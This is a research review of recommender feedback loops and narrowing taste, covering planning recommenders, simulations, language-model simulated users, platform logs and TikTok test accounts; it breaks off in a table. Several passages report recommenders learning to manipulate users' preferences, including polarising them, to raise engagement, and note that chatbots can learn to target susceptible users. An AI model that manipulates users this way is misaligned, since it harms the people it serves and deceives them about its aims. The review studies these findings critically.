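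Narrowing can also be abrupt. In *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, Di Matteo and Sacco (2026) model musical taste as something listeners learn from each encounter, as they balance the comfort of the familiar against the reward of the new. In their simulation, the diversity of consumption falls sharply once algorithmic curation passes a threshold. If real listeners behave this way, an experiment that slightly changes the amount of curation could find almost no effect below the threshold and a large one near it.

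### Recommenders that plan ahead

So far the app has chosen the best next video and changed Ana's taste only as a side effect. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that maximise its total reward over many steps. If the reward is engagement, the system can increase it by changing the user.

A small change to the two-genre example shows this. Suppose Ana's liking for A stays at 0.6 whatever the app does. Her liking for B starts at 0.5, moves 5 per cent of the remaining way to 1 each time the app shows B, and never falls. A myopic recommender, which considers only the next response, always shows A and gets 30 likes in 50 rounds. A recommender that shows only B does worse in each of the first five rounds, but its total is higher from the eleventh round on and reaches about 41 likes after 50. Judged by Ana's initial taste, however, those 50 B videos would get only 25 likes.

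Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe the problem in general terms. A system meant to predict clicks can do better by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict. To do the latter, it may drive away people whose behaviour is hard to predict or change the interests of those who stay. All three would look like progress in a platform's average accuracy figures.

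A myopic objective, which counts only the present reward, normally hides the incentive to change users, because the benefit comes in later rounds. Krueger and colleagues show that this protection can fail. In one test, an agent could gain half a point now but lose a full point in the next round. Under a myopic objective it should have taken the half point every time, and agents with ordinary training did. But when the researchers trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, many agents gave up the half point and did better later. The selection between agents had favoured those that happened to make their own future easier, although no single agent was trained to plan.

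In a toy news recommender, the same selection method made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so it can show only that the method makes them larger. They also tried moving the agents between environments, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news recommender. Platforms also select between systems when they compare several versions and keep the one with the best retention. In principle, this could favour a version that changes its users, even if every version is myopic.

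*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a planning recommender with a myopic one in simulation. The simulated users gradually adopt preferences that are convenient given what they expect the system to show. Users with some preferences also choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

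The planning system scored 7.49 on engagement and the myopic one 5.71. Carroll and colleagues then measured how much users would have valued the same items under their initial preferences. By that standard, the planning system scored −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99. The planning system had moved most users' preferences towards the same region, which made their tastes more alike. The myopic system caused a similar but much weaker shift. Removing the incentive to change users therefore does not remove the system's influence on them, as the two-genre table also shows.

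The researchers also trained a planning system whose reward included how well its choices suited both users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the score under initial preferences rose to 6.21. The choice of standard is debatable. Carroll and colleagues say that a system shouldn't try to freeze people's preferences, and a random feed is only a rough stand-in for life without a recommender. They also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive, which may not be true of real settings.

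Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, diagram the causal paths by which a recommendation can lead to a reward. One path goes directly through the user's response. Another goes through the user's preferences, which a recommendation may change and which then affect later clicks. They say a system exploits user tampering if it learned to make different recommendations from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition can be applied without judging whether the software intends anything.

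Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that makes 30 recommendations to a user, each a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation assumes that posts from the opposing side make people more attached to their own. With left-wing users, the system learned to recommend mostly centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leaning. It then showed mainly right-wing posts, although these earned few clicks at the time, and later collected more clicks on left-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans found tampering for every type of user except the centrist.

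This strategy would be pointless without the assumed backlash against opposing posts. But the example shows that measures of exposure can miss narrowing, because the user's feed looks politically mixed over the whole session while her own preferences become more one-sided.

Planning recommenders exist outside simulations, including in work at YouTube and Meta cited by Carroll and colleagues. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Later work raises the same concern about chatbots, which can learn to target susceptible users.

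### When repetition becomes boring

In all the models of changing taste so far, liking grows with exposure, or at least never falls because of repetition. But people can tire of a favourite song by playing it too often. Psychologists describe this pattern as an inverted U, in which enjoyment first rises with familiarity and then falls. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) cites a review of 81 articles and 268 curves that supports this shape. The drift models may therefore be right about early encounters with an item and wrong about later ones.

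In the two-genre example, boredom can prevent the collapse without any exploration. Suppose Ana likes the first A video with probability 0.6, and that this probability drops by 0.04 with each A video in a row and recovers fully after one B video, which she always likes with probability 0.5. A greedy app that tracked her current liking would repeatedly show three A videos and then one B, because she would like a fourth A video with probability only 0.48. But an app that assumed A had a fixed quality, and estimated it from her average response, would need six A videos before the average fell to 0.5. By the sixth video, her probability of liking A would have dropped to 0.40.

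Samsun Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* summarises a 2026 model of this problem. Like the app that averages all responses, his simulated platform can fail because it doesn't account for how familiarity works. It may show a good item so often that users tire of it, then treat the falling engagement as a sign of lower quality. Its predictions can still be very accurate, because they correctly describe how people respond while the platform keeps behaving the same way. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Dolan's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (2026) reports that, in the model, such a platform eventually stops exploring. It can also alternate between an overplayed good item and a poor one, without discovering that a rest would make the good item enjoyable again.

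Even a platform with a perfect model of familiarity can fail if it evaluates new items over too short a period. Knight's example is hip-hop, which many listeners needed years to appreciate. A recommender that tested it on disco fans in 1978 might have measured low engagement and stopped playing it. Similarly, in the planning example, a trial that ended after ten rounds would have rejected B.

Despite that similarity, the models lead to different judgements of the planning example, in which the app earns more likes by moving Ana from A to B. Carroll and colleagues would flag this as a possible problem, because she initially preferred A. Knight would count it as a success if she had needed time to appreciate B and enjoyed it more in the end. Whether a longer planning horizon helps users therefore depends on whether later engagement reflects real enjoyment, and on how much weight their original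 preferences deserve.

In Knight's model, moderately inaccurate recommendations can make listeners better off in the long run. Errors interrupt the repetition that causes boredom and let listeners hear unfamiliar music, although too many errors produce bad recommendations. Jiang and colleagues found that a little noise can make matters worse because it helps the system find items that reinforce themselves. Unlike in Knight's model, their simulated interests do not fade through repetition.

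Narrowing can also cost Knight's platform money, because bored users engage less. A company that planned far enough ahead would then have its own reason to explore. But the model does not establish how soon real listeners become bored, and people may tire of a song long before they tire of its genre. Dolan reports that Knight ran 1,000 simulated trials for the study and recruited no human participants. Testing the model directly would require experiments lasting years.

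### When clicks conflict with considered wishes

The models above mostly treat engagement as a sign of what the user wants at that moment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop this assumption. In their model, the platform wants to make users happy but sees only what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, a refill might have been welcome.

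The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the impulsive self continues automatically with probability p. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self gets value from the items until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Every item also takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere.

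Suppose q is 0.9, so the considered self wants 10 items on average. Each of these is worth 1.2 and costs 1 in time. Without the impulsive self, the average session has 10 items and a net value of 2. Any item after that is worth nothing and still costs 1. On average the impulsive self adds p / (1 − p) such items:

| p | Items per session | Net value to the considered self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
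| 0.5 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 14 | −2 |

The last row describes what would happen if the user opened the app. But the considered self anticipates this, so once p passes two-thirds, it prefers not to open the app. If a platform gradually makes its content more tempting, engagement therefore rises steadily until the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users delete their accounts.

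Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If q rose enough for the considered self to want 14 items on average, and p was 0, a session would again have 14 items but a net value of 2.8. A platform cannot tell from session length alone which of the two has happened. The conclusion that engagement can harm users thus depends on which content attracts the impulsive self, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not claim that all tempting content is bad.

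The model is about welfare rather than variety, but it changes what narrowing means. Suppose Ana clicks on A with probability 0.6 and on B with probability 0.5, but on reflection would rather watch B. A greedy app still shows her only A, so her feed narrows to the genre she wants less, even though her taste has not changed.

The earlier finding that users did not prefer the political tweets an engagement-based algorithm chose for them comes from an audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published. The researchers asked users about the posts the algorithm selected for them and the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards the other political side, but users slightly preferred its selection overall.

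This supports the premise of Kleinberg and colleagues' model more strongly for political posts than for the feed as a whole. It does not test the prediction that people will suddenly quit, and survey answers may differ from what people would want on reflection. Milli and colleagues then examined the effect of ranking posts by users' stated preferences. The feed would contain less anger and hostility, but it might also show people more posts from their own political side, which could narrow their exposure further.

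## What simulation studies find

In a simulation study, researchers have working recommendation algorithms make suggestions to hundreds of artificial users, often starting from real purchases or ratings, and record what those users consume over many rounds. Most of the models discussed so far instead apply a few equations to one user at a time. Researchers use simulations because platforms rarely let outsiders experiment on them, and because real experiments seldom last long enough for the feedback loop to repeat many times.

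### How a simulation is built

A simulation needs a rule for how users choose. Suppose an online shop shows each simulated user a list of 20 products. The probability that she picks something from the list is called the adoption rate. Otherwise she chooses independently, following a rule the researchers have written, such as a tendency to buy what she has bought before. At an adoption rate of 0.8, four purchases in five come from the list.

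The list comes from a recommender, usually a standard algorithm trained on records of past choices. After each round or simulated month, the researchers add the new choices to the records and retrain the recommender. Retraining closes the feedback loop; without it, a simulation shows only how users respond to a fixed recommender.

Researchers also need a counterfactual, a run in which the same users choose without recommendations. If users' consumption narrows by 10 per cent both with and without a recommender, the recommender did not cause the narrowing. Some influential simulations have no such run.

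*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, distinguishes loops that run through a recommender's training data from loops in which users change their preferences in response to suggestions. The simulations described below that use written choice rules hold users' tastes fixed, so they can show how consumption might narrow but not whether a feed changes what people like.

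### Retraining and similarity between users

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving in every round. Each user has fixed tastes and knows, on average, 98 per cent of an item's value to her before choosing it. She multiplies that known value by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's place in the list, and picks the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place must therefore have more than six times the known value of the item in first place for her to pick it.

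The study compared four recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one matched the attributes of items to the user's past choices, and one relied on the choices of the user's friends. The fourth used matrix factorisation, which learns hidden features of users and items from the record of who chose what. For reference, the study also included a system that listed items at random and an ideal one that ranked them by their true value to each user.

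Chaney and colleagues measured homogenisation by pairing each user with the person the recommender treated as most similar. They computed the Jaccard similarity of what the two had consumed, then subtracted the pair's similarity under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should consume some of the same items anyway.

When the researchers trained each recommender only once, after 50 rounds, and used it for another 50, users became slightly more alike than the ideal but later returned to it. When they retrained it in each of 90 rounds, all four recommenders made users more alike than the ideal, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. The users who got the least value also tended to be those whose consumption had become most like their partner's.

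Chaney and colleagues conclude that updating a recommender without considering the feedback loop leads users to a narrower range of items. But they measured similarity between users, not the variety within one user's consumption. Each simulated user consumes exactly one item per round and never repeats one, so all users finish with the same number of distinct items whatever the recommender does.

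Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, had each simulated user pick a film from her recommendations, and added it to her profile with an estimated rating. Users were more likely to pick films nearer the top of the list. The study tested a list of the most popular films, a method that relies on users with similar ratings, and Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), which learns to rank films a user has chosen above those she has not.

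With all three methods, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round, while the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone fell. The fall was especially clear for BPR. The mix of genres in users' profiles moved away from its starting point, and men's and women's mixes converged. Men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings, and it was women's profiles that moved towards the initial mix of the whole population.

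This simulation has no run without recommendations, and its users take every new film from the recommended list, so their profiles were almost bound to move towards whatever the recommender favoured. Mansoury and colleagues say that the system's representation of users' tastes changed, rather than the tastes themselves. A profile can also move away from its starting point by becoming broader, so the result does not show whether individual consumption narrowed.

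### Narrowing without a recommender

People may narrow their own consumption even without recommendations. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) explains how, using a model of 200 items arranged in a circle so that neighbouring items are similar. Each user tries 20 items, one at a time. She learns how much she likes an item only by trying it, and doing so also changes what she expects from similar items.

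Their small example has four items in the circle, each with an expected value of 0. If the first item a user tries is worth 0.5, she expects 0.25 from each of its two neighbours and 0.125 from the item opposite, so she tries a neighbour next. If it is worth −0.5, she expects −0.25 from each neighbour and −0.125 from the item opposite, which seems to be a reason to move away.

However, she is also less uncertain about the neighbours. The variance of her estimate is 0.75 for each of them and about 0.94 for the item opposite. In the model, a user judges an item by its expected value minus half the variance times her risk aversion. If her risk aversion is above 4/3, she stays close to the item she disliked.

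In the full simulations without recommendations, each user's successive choices became more similar over time. Choices stayed closer together when the values of similar items were more strongly correlated and when users were more averse to risk. A recommender based on how much people in general valued each item led users to explore more widely, but it also made different users' choices more alike by directing everyone to the same parts of the catalogue.

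Among users who were indifferent to risk and had no recommendations, those who consumed a wider range tended to get less value, because they moved to a distant part of the circle mainly after a disappointment.

Aridor and colleagues' study includes the counterfactual that Mansoury and colleagues' lacks, but it does not model retraining, because its recommender starts with the general value of every item and never has to learn it from users. The study shows that a decline in the variety of what someone consumes is not in itself evidence against a recommender. It leaves open whether a recommender trained on its own past effects would also broaden consumption.

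Anwar and colleagues simulate 1,000 users who each consume one new item per round for 100 rounds, both without recommendations and with recommenders that depend on the choices users have made so far. Each item's genre is a position on a line, and the item's value to a user is its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's favourite genre. Users have only a rough idea of an item's quality and genre, and they combine their impressions with information from the recommender, such as how many people have chosen the item.

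Recommenders based on past consumption made users' consumption more alike, but the average variety within each user's consumption stayed about the same. This was because people with mainstream tastes consumed a narrower range of items than they did without recommendations, while people with unusual tastes consumed a wider range. Both changes happened because the recommender drew everyone towards the same popular items.

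Anwar and colleagues also tested what happens if users learn the true genre of every item. Their consumption became narrower than without recommendations, because they could reliably find items close to their preference. Learning both genre and quality had a similar effect. In Aridor and colleagues' model, by contrast, full information broadens consumption.

The two studies reach different results because they assume different things about what people do when they know little. In Aridor and colleagues' model, users stay near what they have tried, whereas in Anwar and colleagues' model, they stray from their favourite genre by mistake. A recommender that corrects the first error will broaden consumption, and one that corrects the second will narrow it. Researchers would have to observe real people to learn which error is more common.

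The results also depend on the recommender's design. When Anwar and colleagues had the recommender compare each item's popularity only with that of other items in its genre, individual diversity rose considerably. Users still became more alike, because they all consumed the most popular items of every genre.

### The diversity paradox

Researchers call it a "diversity paradox" when recommenders raise individual diversity but lower aggregate diversity, as happened when Ana and Ben got a new music recommender. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in simulated shopping on Amazon. Going from no adoption of recommendations to full adoption lowered the average individual Gini at the end of the run by 11 to 35 per cent, which they interpreted as higher individual diversity. But most of the recommenders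 also concentrated total purchases on fewer items.

In 2026, Barlacchi and colleagues extended the simulation to music. They now describe the increase in individual diversity as illusory, because individual diversity falls over time regardless of the adoption rate.

The 2026 study starts from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. The Amazon catalogue has 1,448 items, apparently types of product such as coffee rather than single products, and the Last.fm catalogue has 9,254 artists. The researchers tested eight recommenders, including several neural networks and ItemKNN, which suggests items that tend to appear in other users' histories alongside items the user already has.

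The researchers used the first six months of real data to set up each recommender. They then simulated 24 months, which they call epochs, and retrained the recommender at the end of each one. On every simulated day, a user made as many choices as the real person had made on that date. They tested adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and ran each combination five times.

When a simulated user chooses independently, 40 per cent of the candidates she draws from are items popular with everybody, another 40 per cent are the items she has consumed most often, and the rest are random items that are new to her.

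The study compares different adoption rates at the end of the run, and also compares users from month to month at a fixed adoption rate.

| Measure | Comparison | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity | Higher adoption rate, at the end | Little change, or somewhat higher | Clearly higher |
| Individual diversity | Over 24 months | Falls steadily at every rate | Falls at every rate, then levels off |
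| Aggregate diversity | Higher adoption rate, at the end | Generally lower | Little change |
| Aggregate diversity | Over 24 months | Falls, then more slowly | Falls, then more slowly |
| Similarity between users | Higher adoption rate, at the end | More than doubles for three recommenders | At most about 15 per cent higher |
| Similarity between users | Over 24 months | Rises | Falls very slightly |

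The largest change in aggregate diversity came from SpectralCF, a recommender that treats purchases as links in a network of users and items. On Amazon data, the Gini of all users' purchases combined, or collective Gini, rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In a sample of products, coffee sold 36 per cent more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2. All the others sold less, and sales of electrical outlets fell 86 per cent.

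Much of this concentration seems to come from the recommender rather than from repeated cycles of the loop. When the researchers tested the systems before the simulation began, SpectralCF's recommendations covered only 1.7 per cent of the Amazon catalogue, or about 25 items. The other two recommenders whose collective Gini rose especially sharply, DCN-V2 and BPR, covered 4.1 and 7.5 per cent. The remaining five covered between 39 and 71 per cent.

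### Did the recommender cause the fall in individual diversity?

Barlacchi and colleagues state that individual diversity fell over time at all adoption rates, and the rates they simulated included 0. At that rate, users never choose from the recommended list, and Barlacchi and colleagues had described it in 2025 as the choice rule running without any influence from the recommender. If the statement holds at 0, the simulated users' measured diversity falls even when they ignore the recommender.

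The recommender's effect is the difference between runs with it and runs without it. Barlacchi and colleagues report that the adoption rate mainly changed the starting level of the individual Gini, which then rose similarly at every rate. By their own account, stronger recommender influence did little to speed up the fall in diversity. It did change the level of diversity, which on Last.fm was higher with more adoption. The comparison across adoption rates, which they call illusory, is the one that includes a counterfactual.

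That leaves the question of why diversity falls when nobody follows recommendations. One likely reason is the choice rule. Since 40 per cent of the candidates are a user's own most frequent choices, she keeps meeting the things she already buys. The rule also gives each candidate a score, which apart from a term that is the same for every item is

score = G × log(1 + s) + λ / (1 + s) + noise

where s is the item's total popularity, G is the user's own Gini and λ sets a small bonus for rare items. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

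The Gini in this formula can create a feedback loop even without a recommender. Ignoring the noise and the bonus, and with a softmax temperature of 1, a user with a Gini of 0.2 is about 2.5 times as likely to choose an item with 999 past purchases as one with 9, and a user with a Gini of 0.4 is about 6.3 times as likely. As a user's purchases become more concentrated, she favours popular items more, which may concentrate her purchases further.

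The formula does not represent whether a user likes an item. Her history affects which candidates she considers and how much popularity counts, but she has no taste separate from these habits. A fall in her measured diversity therefore cannot be a change in taste.

However, the choice rule cannot be the whole explanation, because users' diversity also falls at an adoption rate of 1, where they never apply the rule. The study's pseudocode starts with the real data from the first six months and adds every simulated choice without removing any, so the monthly curves may cover each user's whole history. This cumulative counting could lower measured diversity at both extremes of the adoption rate.

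If the Gini is calculated over a user's whole history, it can rise and then level off without any change in habits. Take a shopper who each month buys coffee twice and one type of product she has never bought before. Her Gini is 0.52 after 6 months, 0.61 after 18 and 0.63 after 30. This quick rise and levelling off resembles the pattern that Barlacchi and colleagues describe for Last.fm, though different causes could produce the same shape.

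The published results do not show how much of the fall comes from the recommender, the choice rule or the counting. The appendix gives separate curves for each recommender only at adoption rates of 0.2 and 0.8. Computing each month's Gini separately at an adoption rate of 0 would show whether independent choices really become more concentrated. Rerunning the simulation with the user's own favourites removed from the candidates would show how much the choice rule contributes. The researchers have published their code, so others could run both checks.

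The finding that individual diversity is higher at high adoption rates is also uncertain, because the individual Gini ignores items a user has never consumed. The collective Gini includes the whole catalogue, so the finding of concentration in total Amazon purchases is more reliable than either claim about individuals.

### Language models as simulated users

The choice rules in these studies are only a few lines long, and their details can determine the results. Since 2023, researchers have tried replacing these rules with language models. The model is given a description of a person and a list of items, and it simulates that person's response. Feng and colleagues identify RecAgent (2023) as the earliest framework of this kind for recommenders. A later one, Agent4Rec, was designed to reproduce real users' behaviour and feedback. Both have been used to look for filter bubbles, but Feng and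 colleagues consider those attempts limited in depth.

More recent studies let simulated users develop. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each user a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on past experience. It uses the same feedback loop to compare traditional recommenders with generative ones, which produce recommendations directly, as OneRec does. The study measures how varied users' exposure is and whether the recommender comes to rely on a few of the internal codes that represent items. It also describes SimTok, a simulation of a short-video platform used to look for demographic factors behind increasingly similar content.

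Such users can respond in ways a formula would leave out. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommenders that act as agents, describes simulators in which users can leave a session or rate the recommender, so satisfaction and fatigue affect whether they continue. In principle, these simulators could include the boredom in Knight's model without anyone specifying its exact form.

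But simulated users can respond plausibly without responding accurately. *Autonomous Information Seeking* lists fidelity among its criteria for judging them, which covers whether they match both the distributions in real data and people's causal responses. Most simulators build their user profiles from real interaction records, which helps them match the distributions but doesn't guarantee that they match the causal responses.

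Suppose that 60 per cent of the videos in Ana's feed, and 60 per cent of those she watches, are about baking. One simulated Ana watches whatever the feed offers, and another always seeks out 60 per cent baking. Both match her log. If the feed's share of baking falls to 30 per cent, the first watches half as much baking as before, while the second searches for more. Researchers studying narrowing need to know which simulation is closer to the real Ana, but they cannot tell from a log recorded while the feed stayed the same.

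To test whether simulated users respond to changes in a feed as real people would, researchers need data from feeds that changed for reasons unrelated to the user. They can use randomly selected videos, like those in the KuaiRand dataset, to check how well simulated users predict immediate reactions. Such data provide a much weaker check on predictions of how someone's interests would develop over a year. A stronger test would take a long experiment run on real people, repeat it with simulated users, and compare the sizes of the effects.

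Changes in simulated taste are especially hard to interpret. If a language model reviews a simulated user's month of baking videos and writes "I love baking" into that user's memory, later choices may narrow because of that summary. A real person might have grown tired of baking videos instead. Language models are also trained on texts about filter bubbles, so they might reproduce the behaviour those texts describe. More detailed personas would not remove either problem.

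### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce an effect. Aridor and colleagues, for example, show that uncertainty and risk aversion can narrow consumption without a recommender. This refutes the claim that narrowing always requires one, even if no real person behaves exactly like the simulated users.

Simulations also let researchers compare recommenders using the same users and starting data. In simulations using Amazon data, SpectralCF sent demand almost entirely to the most popular items, while ItemKNN also increased purchases of less popular ones. A company could use such a comparison to decide which systems to test on real users, though the ranking might change if the simulated users chose items by a different rule.

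Chaney and colleagues, Aridor and colleagues, and Anwar and colleagues use quite different choice rules, yet all find that common kinds of recommender make users more alike, which makes the finding more credible. The Amazon simulations mostly show the same effect, but the Last.fm ones show little homogenisation, so the effect depends on the catalogue and the algorithm. Findings on individual diversity are much less consistent. Recommendations increase it in Aridor and colleagues' model and leave its average roughly unchanged in Anwar and colleagues' simulation, while the evidence from Barlacchi and colleagues is ambiguous.

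A simulation can establish how large these effects are on a real platform only if its assumptions match what people do there. Researchers choose the adoption rate, for example, but on a real service it varies between people and may fall when recommendations become repetitive. Test accounts on live platforms replace the simulated recommender with the real one, but their behaviour is still scripted. In 2025, Barlacchi and colleagues wrote that their framework needed checking against long-term observations or experiments, and the newer simulations with language models need the same checks.

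## What activity logs and test accounts show

Simulated users follow rules that researchers wrote, so they may not behave as real people would. Activity logs avoid this problem because they record what real users saw, clicked or played on a working platform. Researchers can also study a real recommender with test accounts that they program to behave in chosen ways. But neither method randomly assigns real people to different recommenders, so neither can easily establish what caused a change in people's behaviour.

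### Followers and ignorers

In *Exploring the filter bubble*, Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) studied MovieLens, a film recommendation website, and used the tags that users attach to films to measure how much the films differ. They found that the site showed people a slightly narrower set of films over time. The narrowing was weaker among users who watched the recommended films, and these users also gave films higher ratings.

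Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*, adapted this approach to Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, and found the opposite. They took five months of logs from 86,192 users, discarded each user's first two months, and picked out two groups. Followers had clicked on something in at least 80 per cent of the recommendation pages they saw, and ignorers in at most 20 per cent.

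Like Nguyen and colleagues, they divided each user's history into blocks with equal numbers of interactions instead of calendar months, so that busy users wouldn't look more varied just because they did more. For each user they computed the average distance between recommended items within the first block of 200 and within the last. The averages for 1,910 users in each group were as follows.

| Group | First block | Last block | Change |
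|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 1.0945 | 1.0882 | −0.6% |
| Ignorers | 1.0992 | 1.0989 | No significant change |

Followers' exposure therefore narrowed, but only by about half a per cent over at most three months. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to how much data the recommender has on each. Followers click more, so the system infers their interests and offers similar items, while it keeps showing ignorers a broad selection because it has little data on them.

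Ge and colleagues also conclude that the recommender reinforced followers' interests, but their evidence for this is weaker. They averaged the positions of the items each user had clicked, grouped users with similar averages into clusters, and compared the clusters at the start with those at the end. On a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means no more agreement than chance, followers scored 0.099 and ignorers 0.077. The two groups did not differ significantly for purchases. Both scores are close to 0, so even the followers' clusters had mostly broken up by the end. An average position also doesn't measure variety. A shopper who clicked on the same wide range of products at the start and at the end would count as having reinforced interests, even though her consumption hadn't narrowed.

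In their other test, Ge and colleagues measured how compact and well separated the original clusters remained. The score fell by an average of 48.4 for followers and 51.0 for ignorers, which they interpret as a sign that followers' interests were more stable. However, they had sorted followers into 19 to 29 clusters and ignorers into 15 to 25, because different numbers fitted the two groups best. Their figures for 20 clusters in both groups show the reverse, with a fall of 52.2 for followers and 50.7 for ignorers.

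### The selection problem

Ge and colleagues suggest that MovieLens may differ from Taobao because film advertising concentrates on commercial releases, so a recommender can still fill its list with niche films. But the users who followed recommendations on the two sites may also have been different kinds of people. Users decide whether to follow recommendations, and whatever leads them to do so may also affect how varied their choices are. This selection problem affects almost every log study, including studies of chatbot conversations.

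Suppose a music app has 100 users with settled interests, who play 4 genres each, and 100 restless users, who play 8. The recommender has no effect on how many genres anyone plays. But settled users are easier to predict and get recommendations that suit them, so 80 of them follow recommendations, compared with 20 of the restless users. Users who follow recommendations then play 4.8 genres on average, while the others play 7.2. A researcher who compared the two groups might conclude that recommendations had reduced the average by 2.4 genres.

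Comparing changes instead of levels would remove this gap, but only if the two kinds of user would otherwise have changed in the same way. If each settled user dropped one genre during the year for reasons unrelated to the recommender, followers would lose 0.8 genres on average and ignorers 0.2. The recommender would again appear to have narrowed listening.

On Taobao, the groups already differed in the first block, where the gap in average distance was 0.0047. The gap in the last block was 0.0107, so about 44 per cent of it was present from the first block. Followers may have had narrower interests before they used the recommender, or it may already have narrowed their feeds during the two months that Ge and colleagues discarded. Those months gave users time to get to know the platform and gave the recommender time to learn about them, but discarding that period left no measurement from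 before the loop began.

A further difficulty is that Ge and colleagues classified people by how often they clicked over the whole period, including the end. If a shopper's interests narrow because she is furnishing a nursery, the recommender will predict her clicks more accurately and she will click more often. She is then more likely to count as a follower, even though the recommendations didn't cause the narrowing.

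### Comparing people with themselves

Comparing different parts of the same person's behaviour can reduce the selection problem. Anderson and colleagues had data on about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million Spotify users during four weeks of July 2019. They focused on paying subscribers because the free version restricts what people can play. For each subscriber, they computed one diversity score for organic listening, such as plays from searches and the user's own playlists, and another for programmed listening, such as plays from radio stations and personalised playlists.

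Organic listening was more diverse than programmed listening for the vast majority of subscribers. Part of the gap may arise because people choose each kind on different occasions. The programmed category also includes playlists compiled by Spotify's editors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the recommender's effect.

Anderson and colleagues then followed subscribers for a year. The diversity of their listening was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between July 2018 and July 2019. Subscribers who became more diverse relative to their peers had shifted towards their own playlists and away from every kind of programmed listening. Recommendations may have been limiting their variety, or they may have become curious about new music first and then searched more and used the radio less. Anderson and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the recommendations caused the difference. Randomised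 experiments on Spotify can address that question more directly.

Narrow listening may be bad for Spotify. Among people in the same logs who played similar numbers of songs, those who listened to more diverse music were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave within a year. Users of the free version were up to 35 points more likely to subscribe if their listening was diverse. If variety causes loyalty, a company that tunes its recommender for retention would have a reason to preserve variety, while one that tunes for the next play might not. But Anderson and colleagues point out that keen music lovers may both listen widely and keep their subscriptions.

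Other researchers have compared people's listening before and after they joined a streaming service. Datta and colleagues, cited by Anderson and colleagues, found that people listened to more music, and more varied music, once they began streaming. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) also finds that people who adopt Spotify listen to a larger set of music. Larger sets overlap more by chance, so listeners would look more alike even if the platform did not steer them. After adjusting for this, the study finds that adopting Spotify made people's listening less similar, especially among heavy users, and that the effect grew over time.

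These results are evidence against the idea that streaming as a whole narrows listening. They are weaker evidence about recommenders, because a new subscriber also gains access to tens of millions of songs without paying for each one. Her listening could be broader than her old record collection but still narrower than if she had explored the same catalogue by herself.

An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. *Follow the guides* sorted users of a music service into four types and looked at how much they repeated songs and how popular their music was. Algorithmic and editorial recommendations could raise or lower diversity, depending on the type of user. The study therefore uses the term "filter niches" instead of "filter bubbles".

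### Logs of short-video apps

Short-video apps are closer to Ana's baking feed, since the recommender chooses almost everything their users see. *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble* (Sukiennik, Li and Gao, 2024) studied narrow exposure on such apps and, as mentioned earlier, found a stronger filter bubble when it used more detailed categories.

Researchers can also use logs to compare heavy and light users of an app. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) tracks a filter bubble ratio over time for active and inactive users separately. Fu and colleagues (2024) state their conclusion about a Chinese video platform in their paper's title, *Heavy users fail to fall into filter bubbles*. If a feedback loop were the main cause of narrowing, one might expect the most narrowing among heavy users, who go through the loop most often. But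 these users may have had wider interests to begin with.

### How quickly a feed locks on to a topic

A test account has no prior interests, which removes one source of selection. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* ran TikTok's mobile app with such accounts on simulated phones to measure how quickly the feed concentrates on a topic. Each account searched for one topic and watched the first 25 results. It then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching every video on its topic to the end and skipping the others within two seconds. A comparison account skipped every video.

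| Topic | On-topic videos out of 200, interested account | On-topic videos out of 200, comparison account |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 89 | 17 |
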